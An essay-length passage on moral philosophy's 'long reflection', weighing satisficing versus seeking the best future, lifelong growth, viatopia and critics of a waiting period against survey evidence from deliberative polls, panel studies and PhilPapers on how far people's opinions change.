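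Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has proposed a standard of adequacy for values themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode, introduces his plan for an AI that would infer a person's preferences and combine them into an "adequate utility function", a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. The AI would start from partial preferences, such as wanting company or wanting to avoid pain, and weight them using the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. If a man wished he cared less about status, his desire for status could count for less. A default method would deal with conflicts that the person's meta-preferences left open. Armstrong prefers an adequate result to an elegant one because seeking elegance might sacrifice things that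 people really want.

To show why adequacy might be enough, he gives the example of an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people would reject a life of total loneliness, so even a rough synthesis of their preferences should rule it out. A rough synthesis could differ greatly from the ideal one and still produce a world that ranks very highly by the ideal one. If people held moral reflection to a similar standard, they could stop once they had ruled out the futures they would hate, even if they had not found the one they would like most.

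Whether that is acceptable depends on how much people mind missing the best possible future. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that acting on the wrong moral theory could lose nearly all the value people could have realised. For example, if pleasure is what matters, a society devoted to satisfying desires might produce very little of value. An anti-realist who wants the best possible future by her own standards also has reason to worry about this. But someone who wants a very good future, and doesn't mind if a better one was possible, may lose nothing she cares about.

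Adequacy is harder to achieve when one view's ideal is another view's disaster. The same author gives the example of two theories about the value of a population. Totalists add up everybody's welfare. Critical-level theorists first subtract a threshold from each person's welfare, so each person below the threshold makes the population worse. Suppose the threshold is 2. A future with a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, is worth plus one trillion to the totalist and minus one trillion to the critical-level theorist, so they can't agree that it is good enough.

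They could, however, agree on another future, with ten billion people at a welfare of 10, which is worth 100 billion to the totalist and 80 billion to the critical-level theorist. If both are satisficers, they can quickly settle on this future without resolving their theoretical dispute. A totalist who wants the best outcome would be giving up nine-tenths of the larger population's value, so she has reason to keep arguing for a very long time.

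### Two people after ten years

Suppose Ines and Tom each spend ten years considering whether it would be good to fill other galaxies with happy people. Both read the main arguments and get to know people who disagree with them.

Ines ends up convinced that people should care for those who exist, and that creating additional happy people is not a goal worth pursuing. She can argue the opposite case so well that its supporters take her for one of them, which is a test Gloor suggests for whether someone understands the options. Another ten years of reflection would keep her from work she now wants to do, and might weaken a view she has organised her life around. Gloor thinks that losing such a conviction would be as bad for her as missing a moral truth, because she cares about concrete things, such as people's suffering, whether or not everyone else would come to share her view. Her wishes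 therefore support acting on her conviction now. They may also support more reflection on questions she has left open, such as which animals and machines are conscious.

Tom has formed no conviction, and what his wishes support depends on why. If he expects neuroscientists to change how he understands happiness, he has good reason to wait for their results, and since he has no conviction to lose, he loses only time by waiting. If he instead sees all the options clearly and feels drawn to none of them, another decade of the same reading would probably leave him undecided. He could then accept that his values on this question are under-defined, or give some weight to each view. Gloor finds nothing wrong with either choice as long as Tom knows what he is doing.

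Tom may also never have tried to form an opinion, because he expected the right answer to become obvious. Gloor warns that people who don't practise forming convictions can mistake their lack of practice for a sign that it is too early to form them. Tom might learn more from defending one view for six months than from reading about all the views for ten more years.

So after the same ten years, Ines wants to stop reflecting on this question, while Tom might want anything from no more reflection to several decades of it. Ines's conviction gives Tom no reason to stop. If she wanted to launch ships that nobody could call back, his wishes would count too. Gloor compares people with different moral convictions to members of opposing political parties, who can hold strong views and still respect the democratic process. Under a fair process, Ines may have to wait longer for a joint decision than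 she would to decide for herself.

### What people who feel finished may have missed

The main objection to stopping after years or decades is that people can feel finished without knowing what they have missed. A commenter on Dai's essay argues that people have "ethical data" only about what they have experienced, and that applying their values to very unfamiliar situations is like extending a trendline far beyond the data. Ines has never met a digital mind or lived for three hundred years. She can't list the insights such experiences would give her, so she can't tell how much those insights would matter.

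Gloor concedes that he expects new moral insights, and perhaps even "moral revolutions", once people can think under better conditions. But he adds that moral progress since the eighteenth century looks less impressive beside the work of Jeremy Bentham, who was already arguing for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and who took the suffering of animals seriously. If one man could get so far in a lifetime, perhaps people have since spent more time persuading one another than making discoveries. However, Bentham is easier to pick out in hindsight than he was at the time, when there were many confident reformers and people didn't know which ones later generations would admire.

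In the case of people who already hold convictions, Gloor replies by comparing the possible moral views to mountains, some of them hidden by fog. Some fog always remains, so everybody has a reason to keep reflecting. That reason is stronger the more a person thinks is hidden, and weaker the more attached she is to a view she can already see. Someone with a conviction would give up something valuable by going back to having no view, and she can still be open to argument. Gloor uses "conviction" to mean little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and he expects people to be wrong about this now and then. They want to guard against changing their minds for reasons they wouldn't endorse, such as pressure from friends.

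This is a good answer to the demand that Ines give up her conviction merely because other people don't share it, but a weaker one if she would drop the conviction herself on learning some fact. In that case her present wishes already include learning the fact, and her confidence doesn't show that no such fact exists.

There is also evidence that people reason badly about views they identify with. Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, reviews experiments in which participants interpreted the results of fictional studies. More reflective people did better on topics that were not political. On topics such as gun control, participants on the left and the right tended to misread evidence against their own policies, and the more reflective ones did so more. Other studies in his review found that reflective people were better at telling accurate news from fake news, so reflection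 sometimes helps. But a conviction of Gloor's kind is often part of a person's identity, so Ines should be wary of her sense that she has finished reflecting.

The same evidence counts against a longer reflection. If Ines tends to defend what she already believes, she might spend the next ten years finding better arguments for it. Critics and new experiences would probably help her more than extra time would. A commenter under *For A Deep Reflection* argues that any step in an argument may be wrong, so the more steps people take before they test their ideas against the world, the more likely they are to make a catastrophic mistake. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of a hundred steps would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The commenter wants people to reflect while humanity expands into space, and opposes any reflection that delays the expansion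 by much. That does little to protect against settling a galaxy on the wrong principles, but it is reasonable for choices that people can still revise.

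## The case for lifelong growth without a waiting period

A woman deciding whether to have a child can keep becoming wiser after she decides, so her wish to grow is no reason to delay having one. If people most want to grow, their present wishes support lifelong reflection without a waiting period, unless some particular act would stop them from growing.

The American philosopher John Dewey wrote the classic defence of growth as an aim. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argued that education is growth and "has no end beyond itself". He objected to treating children as unfinished adults whose growth matters only because it brings them up to a fixed standard. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), he applied the idea to ethics. He regarded health, honesty and justice as directions in which a life can change rather than goods a person can acquire once and for all. He wrote that growth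 itself is "the only moral 'end'".

Dewey also criticised the idea that education is preparation for later life, and his criticism applies to the long reflection. He thought pupils who learn something only because they will need it years later have little motive to start, so they procrastinate. He believed people prepare best for the future by getting all they can out of the present. A society that thought of the next thousand years as preparation might lose interest in the same way.

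The usual objection to Dewey is that people can grow in bad directions, as a burglar does when he gets better at burglary. In *Experience and Education* (1938), Dewey replied that we should ask whether growth in one direction helps or hinders growth in general. He expected burglary to hinder it, but a clever burglar might learn a lot about locks, architecture and human nature. An anti-realist can answer more simply that hardly anyone wants to grow in just any direction. The woman wants to become wiser and kinder by standards she roughly accepts now, though she expects to refine them.

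### What follows from wanting to keep values open

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about how to improve humanity's long-run prospects, suggested in 2024 that reflection may continue into the far future rather than forming a distinct phase. People would take up new questions, some of them local, as they arose. If he is right, settlers in another star system could work out how to treat whatever they found there, and nobody would need to have answered that question before they left.

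Cotton-Barratt still thinks the way this process starts matters a great deal. He hopes humanity will reach what he calls the basin of good reflective governance. A society in this basin makes decisions well enough to keep improving how it decides, so it tends to stay there. But other basins are just as hard to leave. A thoughtful dictatorship could reflect for millions of years and still miss what is valuable. He doesn't think anyone understands good reflection well enough yet to commit humanity to one version of it. For now, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which make a good outcome more likely without settling the details.

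Someone who likes this picture might never want her values frozen. That wish rules out value lock-in, but it doesn't imply that everyone should wait indefinitely before doing anything irreversible. Some irreversible acts, such as having a child, leave people free to change their values.

To justify a waiting period, she must also believe that a particular act would probably freeze people's values if they did it now, and would be less likely to do so later. This is plausible for sending out self-replicating probes with fixed instructions, but not for building a railway. Even where the belief is true, it supports postponing only that act, and only while delay keeps reducing the danger. If the probes would freeze people's values however long humanity waited, her wish would be a reason never to send them.

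Dewey's own account of deliberation fits this view. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described deliberating as rehearsing different courses of action in the imagination. He pointed out that people can take back an imagined act but can't undo the consequences of a real one. That is a good reason to rehearse carefully before an irreversible act. But the rehearsal is for that act, and people can get on with the rest of their lives in the meantime.

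The wish to keep growing also conflicts with Ord's hope that a long reflection would lead to a final answer. A person who never wants her values frozen would object to fixing them at the end of the reflection as well as at the beginning. Ten thousand years of thought might make her more confident in the values that humanity was about to fix, but she would still want to be able to change them.

Her wish also doesn't oblige other people to keep their values open. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that some religious believers might not want to risk their faith by reflecting on it, and that future technology could let people shield themselves from opposing ideas or even alter their own minds. The woman may think this would be a sad way to live, but if there is no moral truth, she can't say that believers who do this ought to want otherwise. She can still object if they try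 to lock in her values along with their own.

### Whether a pause would help people grow

Critics of the long reflection argue that a pause could leave people with less to learn from. MacAskill's example of Aristotle suggests that living in a slave society made Aristotle's ethics worse. Stocker replies that if circumstances explain the faults of great works, they may also explain the strengths. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to be a possession for all time, but he could write it only because he lived when and where he did. Stocker doubts that philosophers would do better work cut off from such circumstances.

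He adds that society would still influence people's thinking during the long reflection. If humanity could reach that period only by creating and then destroying trillions of conscious AIs, philosophers whose society depended on this practice might defend it as blindly as Aristotle defended slavery.

Stocker's point about circumstances matters more if there is no moral truth. A realist can say that events only help or hinder people in seeing what is already true. For an anti-realist, what people live through partly determines what they come to value. A quiet millennium would therefore give people different values from an eventful one, and it is hard to see why the values formed in the quiet one should have more authority.

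A writer who uses the name Larks made the related argument in 2022 that people think better when they suffer for their mistakes. A tribe with too many false beliefs about animals goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. But ideas also spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or shame those who doubt them. Larks fears that if humanity stopped competing and expanding, ideas would spread mainly for these other reasons. In an economy that didn't grow, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put more effort into politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Larks concludes that people should reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles other galaxies, instead of finishing their reflection first.

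Larks gives the example of Japan, which closed itself off from most of the world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance as a result. The example is weak. Seki Takakazu, a mathematician of that period, worked out the theory of determinants at about the same time as Leibniz, and Japan became one of the most literate societies in the world.

Competition is also better at correcting some beliefs than others. A sugar merchant who misjudged the price of sugar would soon find out, but one who thought it acceptable to use slaves to grow it could get rich. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that the habits of careful thought people learn in engineering or business also help them think about ethics. They probably do, up to a point. So Larks gives a good reason to expect people in a stagnant society to reason worse, but a weaker reason to think competition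 gives people values they would endorse.

The version of the long reflection in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) leaves room for people to learn by living. Societies would try out different ways of life, and people could move fairly freely between them, which would provide some evidence about which societies are better. Larks doubts that migration would be a reliable guide. A pleasant society where people had few children could keep attracting young adults from the society that raised them, and so seem better than that society even though it couldn't survive alone. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might limit the population of any one country so that no culture could dominate the rest. The most attractive countries might then have to turn migrants away, and migration figures would no longer reflect their popularity.

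Larks admits that it isn't clear whether the long reflection would forbid economic growth, and says the criticism is aimed at one way of carrying out the plan. How much a pause would harm growth therefore depends on which activities it stops.

### Ordinary change and radical steps

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argued that the pause would have to stop a great deal. Many small, separate choices push in the same direction. Within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously difficult, even if possible in principle. For example, no one decided that cities should spread out for miles around the car, but moving everyone back now would be a huge undertaking.

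Preventing changes like this for centuries would require controlling ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks this would take much stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, because those are a few exceptional dangers, and he says it would deserve the name "world government". People living under it would get used to a static world in which they debated values, and many would come to think of it as ideal, so the pause might never end. He allows that humanity might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time before especially important decisions.

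Ord replied in the comments under Dai's essay that Hanson had attacked a straw man, since only radical steps such as building superintelligence would be postponed. He mentioned Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as examples of the narrower tools people could use in the meantime.

Ord's reply answers the charge that the long reflection would freeze ordinary life, because stopping a few dangerous projects is more like controlling nuclear weapons than planning every city. The reply also brings him closer to Hanson, who accepts that limited delays may be possible, though they would still disagree about whether a delay of several centuries counts as limited.

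But someone would have to decide which steps are radical. A treatment that stopped ageing might transform families and politics, and slow the turnover of opinions between generations. Yet it is hard to imagine people agreeing to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding anyone to live past 120 until philosophers had considered the matter for a thousand years. Researchers might even reach the forbidden treatment through a series of steps that each looked like ordinary medicine.

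Stocker's argument about incentives also applies to Ord's narrower proposal. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that leaving early would be in its interest. The more likely someone is to leave, the less the others can expect to gain by waiting, and the more tempted they will be to leave too. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people back. He goes too far when he says that people would know the chance of completing the reflection was zero, since that assumes that the reward for leaving first is large enough and that nobody could stop a departing ship. But if he is right about the reward, limiting the ban to radical steps wouldn't help much, because people would gain most from taking those steps first.

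Ordinary change would also keep altering people's values while they reflected. This should trouble anyone who wants stable conditions in which to reach a final answer, but not someone who wants to keep growing, because she learns from new work, new neighbours and new inventions. She could accept Ord's plan without giving up much of what she wants, unless she hopes to grow by doing something he would postpone, such as enhancing her own mind or travelling to another star.

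A commenter under Dai's essay proposes that people in unfamiliar situations move forward a little, see what happens and then deliberate about what to do next. The commenter would begin with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This is close to Dewey's view that people learn by acting, and it works well as long as each step leaves people able to respond to what they learn. It offers little help with a step that cannot be reversed once taken, such as sending out the probes.

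### Viatopia

MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, is another way to keep values open. He compares it to higher ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go. He set out the idea in January 2026 as an alternative to utopianism and protopianism. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it. Protopians, a name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger destination in mind. MacAskill thinks that utopians are too confident about what is good, and that protopians have no way to choose between urgent problems when many arrive at once.

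His list of what a viatopia might contain starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. Forethought's essay suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. People who disagree about the ideal future could still agree to pursue these.

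A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter edition of the essay, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

The definition allows for a waiting period but doesn't require one. Suppose that the best feasible outcome is worth 100, and that a society has a 50% chance of a future worth 90 and a 50% chance of a worthless one. Its expected value is 45, so it isn't a viatopia. If committing to postpone one irreversible act for a century raised the chance of the good future to 60%, the expected value would rise to 54 and the society would qualify. Another society might reach 54 by improving its courts and schools, without a waiting period.

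MacAskill doesn't want to make a long duration part of the concept. He expects superintelligence to make thinking so abundant that reflection might not take much calendar time. As Dai points out, a viatopia would also come after superintelligence. Ord would have the long reflection come before superintelligence, which is one of the steps he most wants to postpone.

But MacAskill does favour postponing some acts. When he spoke to Wiblin in February 2026, he gave the example of a rule against settling other star systems before 2100, because he doesn't think humanity is ready to decide how to govern or share out space. He calls this kind of rule lock-out, meaning that people commit to keeping a decision open. He recognises that the ban would itself be a big decision. It would impose a waiting period of about 74 years on one kind of act and leave people free to do almost everything else.

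In the same interview, MacAskill opposed an immediate halt to training more capable AI, but supported slowing down once AI systems could do AI research themselves. The purpose of the slowdown would be to give people time to study those systems before building much stronger ones. It wouldn't require anyone to finish working out what a good life is.

A reader of the newsletter edition asks whether humanity should aim for a viatopia "all the way down", in which even people in the very distant future give only provisional answers about how to live, but isn't sure that this is coherent. It would be unattractive if it meant collecting options and never using them. If the woman kept every career and every family open until she was eighty, she would have had none of them. But MacAskill counts a society's whole history as its outcome, so the time people spend on the way counts too. If they lived well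 while they kept learning, that could itself be a near-best future, and they would not need to move on to another.

### Whether anyone could want to grow forever

At the end of his essay, Stocker asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could do philosophy together for 10,000 years. One possible answer is that people would get bored, as the philosopher Bernard Williams suggested in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any more, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

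Williams thought that people's reason to go on living comes from their categorical desires, which don't depend on the assumption that they will be alive anyway. The wish to see a child grow up can give someone a reason to stay alive, whereas the wish for a comfortable old age matters only if she will live to be old. Williams argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could mean something to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why the present Elina should care about that future life, since it may have nothing to do with the aims that make her want to survive.

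Williams's argument challenges anyone who wants to grow forever, because growing means changing. The woman may escape boredom by becoming someone whose concerns mean nothing to her now. It is then hard to see how her present wishes could support that person's life.

In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), John Martin Fischer replied to both parts of the argument. He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. If a man who is afraid of heights climbs a mountain to prove that he can, he has no reason to do it again. But people can return indefinitely to other pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, if they leave enough time in between. Fischer also pointed out that people already expect their characters to change in ordinary lives. Someone who loves the pace of a big city may expect to prefer warmth and quiet when she is old, without finding her old age unattractive now.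 He thought that what matters is how the change comes about, so she could welcome one that came from her own experience and reasoning but not one that came from brainwashing.

Fischer's reply is convincing for changes that a person can roughly foresee. The city lover can picture a quiet house by the sea and see why she might like it, but she can't picture herself after ten thousand years of growth. A long series of changes, each of which seemed reasonable at the time, might turn her into someone she would now find repellent. Carlsmith had a similar worry about the version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Even if the city lover would approve of each change as it came, that doesn't commit her to approving now of the end result.

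But she can want to keep growing without wanting to grow forever. At every age she might hope for more years to learn and change, and still find the thought of doing so for eternity unbearable. Williams similarly thought that death is usually a misfortune for a person who still has categorical desires, even though an endless life would be intolerable. So a wish to grow with no end date is coherent even if Williams is right about immortality.

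His argument also suggests a danger in long waiting periods. Most categorical desires are for particular things, such as raising a child, finishing a book or curing a disease. A pause that postponed all of these would leave people with few reasons to want the time they had. Ord's version would postpone very few of them, though it would be hard on someone who most wanted to reach another star.

A society can avoid Elina's boredom more easily than one person can, because it keeps gaining children to whom everything is new. Stocker suggests that people might put up with a very long reflection only if they lived to see the end of it. But if people lived that long, and had fewer children to keep the population steady, there would be fewer newcomers to take an interest in questions that had begun to bore everyone else.

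## Whether further deliberation keeps paying

After thinking for a year about whether to have a child, the woman will want to spend a second year on it only if she expects to gain something. Most people learn more from their first few conversations about a hard choice than from the twentieth. If moral reflection works like that, the wish to get things right could stop giving people a reason to continue long before a thousand years have passed. Nobody has studied anything like the long reflection, but social scientists have measured how far opinions move over a weekend, over decades of adult life and from one generation to the next.

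A change of mind isn't always an improvement. The woman might change hers because a friend wore her down, and she might benefit from a year of thought that left her with the same view but better reasons for it. By her present wishes, reflection is worthwhile when it changes her in ways she would endorse or gives her confidence she is entitled to. Still, if further thought left almost everyone's values unchanged, it would be hard to argue for thousands of years of it.

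### A weekend in Dallas

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring those people together to discuss the issues for a few days, and then survey them again. One such poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. Participants received briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked. From Thursday to Sunday, they talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the 523 registered voters who completed the poll with a control group of 844 who answered the same questions without taking part.

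Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of one party had started at one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other party had started at the opposite end, and most of each party leaned toward its own end. Over the four days, Republican support for one of these proposals, taking in fewer refugees, fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for another, giving every newborn a government bond to spend on education or other essentials at 18, fell from 62% to 21%. The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount, while the control group hardly moved. Each party's rating of the other also rose by 13 or 14 points on a warmth scale from 0 to 100.

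After deliberating, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals. Fishkin and colleagues had expected the largest effect on polarised questions, because they thought partisans had formed their views on those after hearing only one side. If that explanation is right, further deliberation should soon have less effect, because a person can hear the other side's best argument for the first time only once.

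The changes also faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score, from most liberal to most conservative, and repeated the questions in July 2020. After ten months, the participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining effect seemed to vanish when they were compared with the control group.

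Yet the weekend did seem to have a lasting effect. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attributed this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had been no better at this when they left Dallas, so they had kept learning on their own.

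If a participant's view of refugees softened in September and hardened again by July, an anti-realist can't ask which opinion was closer to the moral truth. Fishkin and colleagues treat the September opinion as the considered one, pointing out that afterwards memories fade and people go back to their usual company and news. But four days in a hotel among friendly strangers might also have given her opinions that don't fit the rest of her life. The surveys can't show which reading is right, because that depends on whether she would rather be the person she was in September or the one she was in July.

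On either reading, the fading is a problem for anyone who expects the gains from reflection to accumulate. If the gains from each weekend disappear within a year, a thousand weekends will leave a person about where one weekend would. Participants in a long reflection would have to store its results in something more durable than their memories, such as books, habits or institutions.

These studies concern policies, and much of the change may have been in people's beliefs about what the policies would do rather than in their values. The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas, so they may have differed from the control group from the start, although the two groups were similar on most of the measures the researchers checked. We also can't infer the effects of a decade of deliberation from those of a long weekend.

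### What changes during adult life

To find out whether adults change their views for good, researchers need to put the same questions to the same people over several years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer. In the first, which they call active updating, she starts from her previous answer and adjusts it:

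y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is her answer at time t, and v(t) stands for anything that has newly influenced her. Because each answer builds on the last, a change carries forward. In the second account, settled dispositions, she has a fixed baseline, U, and departs from it only briefly:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The two accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they have settled dispositions, both should predict it equally well.

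One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all the switches had been mistakes or passing moods, we would expect about half of the switchers, or 129 people, to repeat their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The excess is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

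Kiley and Vaisey found a similar result for most of the 183 questions they examined. On more than half of them, less than 1% of people made a lasting change to their answer, and the share never exceeded 5%. There was no sign of lasting change on 75 questions. The largest changes concerned confidence in the government's executive branch, confidence in banks and people's chances of finding a good job. The period included a financial crisis and a change of president, so people may have been responding to events rather than revising their values. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) extended the work to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence that people settle most of their answers before adulthood.

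Each panel lasted only four years, which is a short time for detecting a change in someone's values. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years, and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the changes were small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change at about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a ten-point question with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is less than a fifth of a point. At that pace, a person would move less than one point in fifty years.

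Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much such changes contribute to the differences between people. They took 609 questions from seven surveys and set aside random fluctuation. They divided the remaining variation into V(D), the stable differences between people, and V(C), the changes that people made while the survey ran. The share due to change is

ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

Its median was about 9%, and its highest value on any question was 26%. These figures understate the influence of adult life as a whole, because a woman who changed her mind at thirty and joined a survey at fifty is counted as having always held her new view.

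Education seems to go with more stable views. On over 80% of the questions from the American survey, change made up a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among other people. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college fixes people's outlook instead of opening them to new information. The figures fit two explanations. Graduates may have already met more of the arguments and have less left to learn, as we would expect if deliberation has diminishing returns. Or they may be better at defending what they already think, as the experiments that Byrd reviewed would suggest.

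The people in these panels were going about their ordinary lives, so the panels can't show what they would have come to value if they had spent those years examining their values. Kiley and Vaisey's method also misses any shift that moves everyone equally. If all Americans had become slightly more sympathetic to animals by the same amount, the model would have absorbed the change into a constant. The panels do show that ordinary adult life seldom changes a person's outlook greatly. A waiting period in which people mostly carried on as usual would probably leave the people who began it with much the same values.

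Where age made a difference, people under 30 usually changed more than older people, but on eight questions the older group changed more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suspect that people don't form clear views on some subjects until they have to deal with them. If so, the woman may not find out what she thinks about raising children by waiting until she is sure.

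### Philosophers eleven years later

Philosophers deliberate for a living, so their opinions might be a better guide to what sustained thought does. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed the profession in November 2009 and received 3,226 responses, 1,803 of them from people who taught philosophy or had a doctorate in it. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions, up from 30 questions in 2009.

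In 2009, 56% of the philosophers at leading departments accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% favoured anti-realism. In 2020, among a broader group, the figures were 62% and 26%. Eleven more years of professional argument therefore left the question of whether there is a moral truth to find about as open as before. Philosophers had not agreed on a theory of right and wrong either. In 2020, 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some accepted more than one.

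The six-point rise in realism does not show how many philosophers changed their minds, because the 2020 survey covered more departments and the 2009 survey gave people fewer ways to endorse a combination of views. To allow for this, PhilPapers publishes three comparisons over time, covering comparable departments, the same departments and the same people. Only the last can show individuals changing their minds, because a department's views can also shift when older members retire and younger ones arrive. Even that comparison can hide many changes of mind if they go in opposite directions and cancel out.

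These surveys are good evidence that a decade of expert argument doesn't produce agreement, but weaker evidence that the argument did the philosophers no good. Someone can remain a consequentialist for eleven years while learning a great deal about which objections to take seriously. Philosophers also build careers on defending positions, and may spend little of their working time asking what they themselves want.

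### New people with new opinions

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, support was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults seldom change their views for good, much of a shift like this must come from older people dying and younger people taking their place. Kiley and Vaisey think their results broadly support this account. Edelmann and colleagues cite other research finding that this replacement explains somewhat more of the difference in people's attitudes than events that affect all ages at once.

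Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from roughly one adult in eight in 1988 to nearly half in 2010, and the sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed most of the rise to people changing their opinions rather than to new generations. So adults can revise a moral view within a couple of decades when their society argues about it and, perhaps, when they find that the argument concerns their friends and relatives.

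Generational replacement is slower, and more deliberation doesn't speed it up. Suppose that 20% of today's adults believe that eating animals is wrong, that 80% of each new generation will believe it, and that nobody changes their mind. If new adults replace the old ones at an even rate over sixty years, the belief will reach 50% after thirty years and 80% after sixty.

A reflection of 10,000 years would span more than 300 generations. If most moral change comes from younger generations replacing older ones, almost everything the reflection achieved would consist of later people holding views that those who began it never came to share. That does little for the woman's wish to improve herself, because she would not have grown wiser just because people she would never meet grew up thinking differently.

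She may have another wish that does cover them. A father might feel uneasy when he sees two men kiss, be ashamed of the feeling, and be glad that his daughter doesn't have it. He has tried and failed to get rid of it, and he hopes the people who come after him will have better values than he can manage. Someone with many wishes like this has a reason to favour reflection that goes on for generations.

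But replacement spreads bad values as efficiently as good ones. The daughter lacks her father's unease partly because of what she learned from school, friends and television, and in another country she might have learned to hate foreigners. The father's wish therefore supports leaving the question to later generations only to the extent that he trusts the influences that will shape them.

### Whether the questions run out

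The weekend in Dallas suggests that the first hours of deliberation help most, but new moral questions keep arising. In 1700, nobody could have worried about whether a computer program might suffer. Forethought gives the example of digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. Past reforms often came about because wronged people protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and people who will never exist can't object to their non-existence. If the remaining questions mostly concern beings who can't speak up for themselves, people will have to answer them by deliberate thought, and may need more of it than in the past.

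A lull in new arguments doesn't necessarily mean that moral reflection is finished, because later developments can raise new questions. A society that had heard every argument about the animals it knew might have decades of new thinking to do when it learned to build minds. Whether this possibility supports thousands of years of reflection depends on how quickly important new considerations become scarce.

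Suppose a society makes ten moral discoveries in its first decade of reflection and half as many in each decade that follows. It will make only about ten more, however long it continues. If the rate instead falls more slowly, so that the hundredth year brings a hundredth as many discoveries as the first and the thousandth year a thousandth as many, the total keeps growing without limit, but each tenfold extension of the period adds about the same number. The 9,000 years between year 1,000 and year 10,000 would add roughly as many as the 90 years between year 10 and year 100.

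Nobody knows which pattern moral thought follows, if either. Under the second pattern, there is always more to learn, even after learning has become very slow. How much delay people should accept for such gains is a separate question.

### Whether people would end up agreeing

Ord hopes that a long reflection could lead people towards agreement. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt this. People already agree that health and wealth are good, but in their view this is partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want will both be glad to see a disease cured. If they gain much greater power to shape lives, they may disagree about how to use it. The first might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the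 second would consider a poor life.

The essay compares people's views to walkers. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that reflection may be at least partly a random walk. If it were entirely random, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

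They think agreement is more likely if there is a moral truth, though people might then avoid learning it or fail to act on it. If there isn't, they see little reason to expect agreement even between people who accept the same moral theory. Two people might both conclude that the best future contains the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The two would still have to decide which experiences are the most pleasant, including some that nobody has had, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They would have only their own preferences to judge which experiences were best. A small difference in those judgments could lead each to regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

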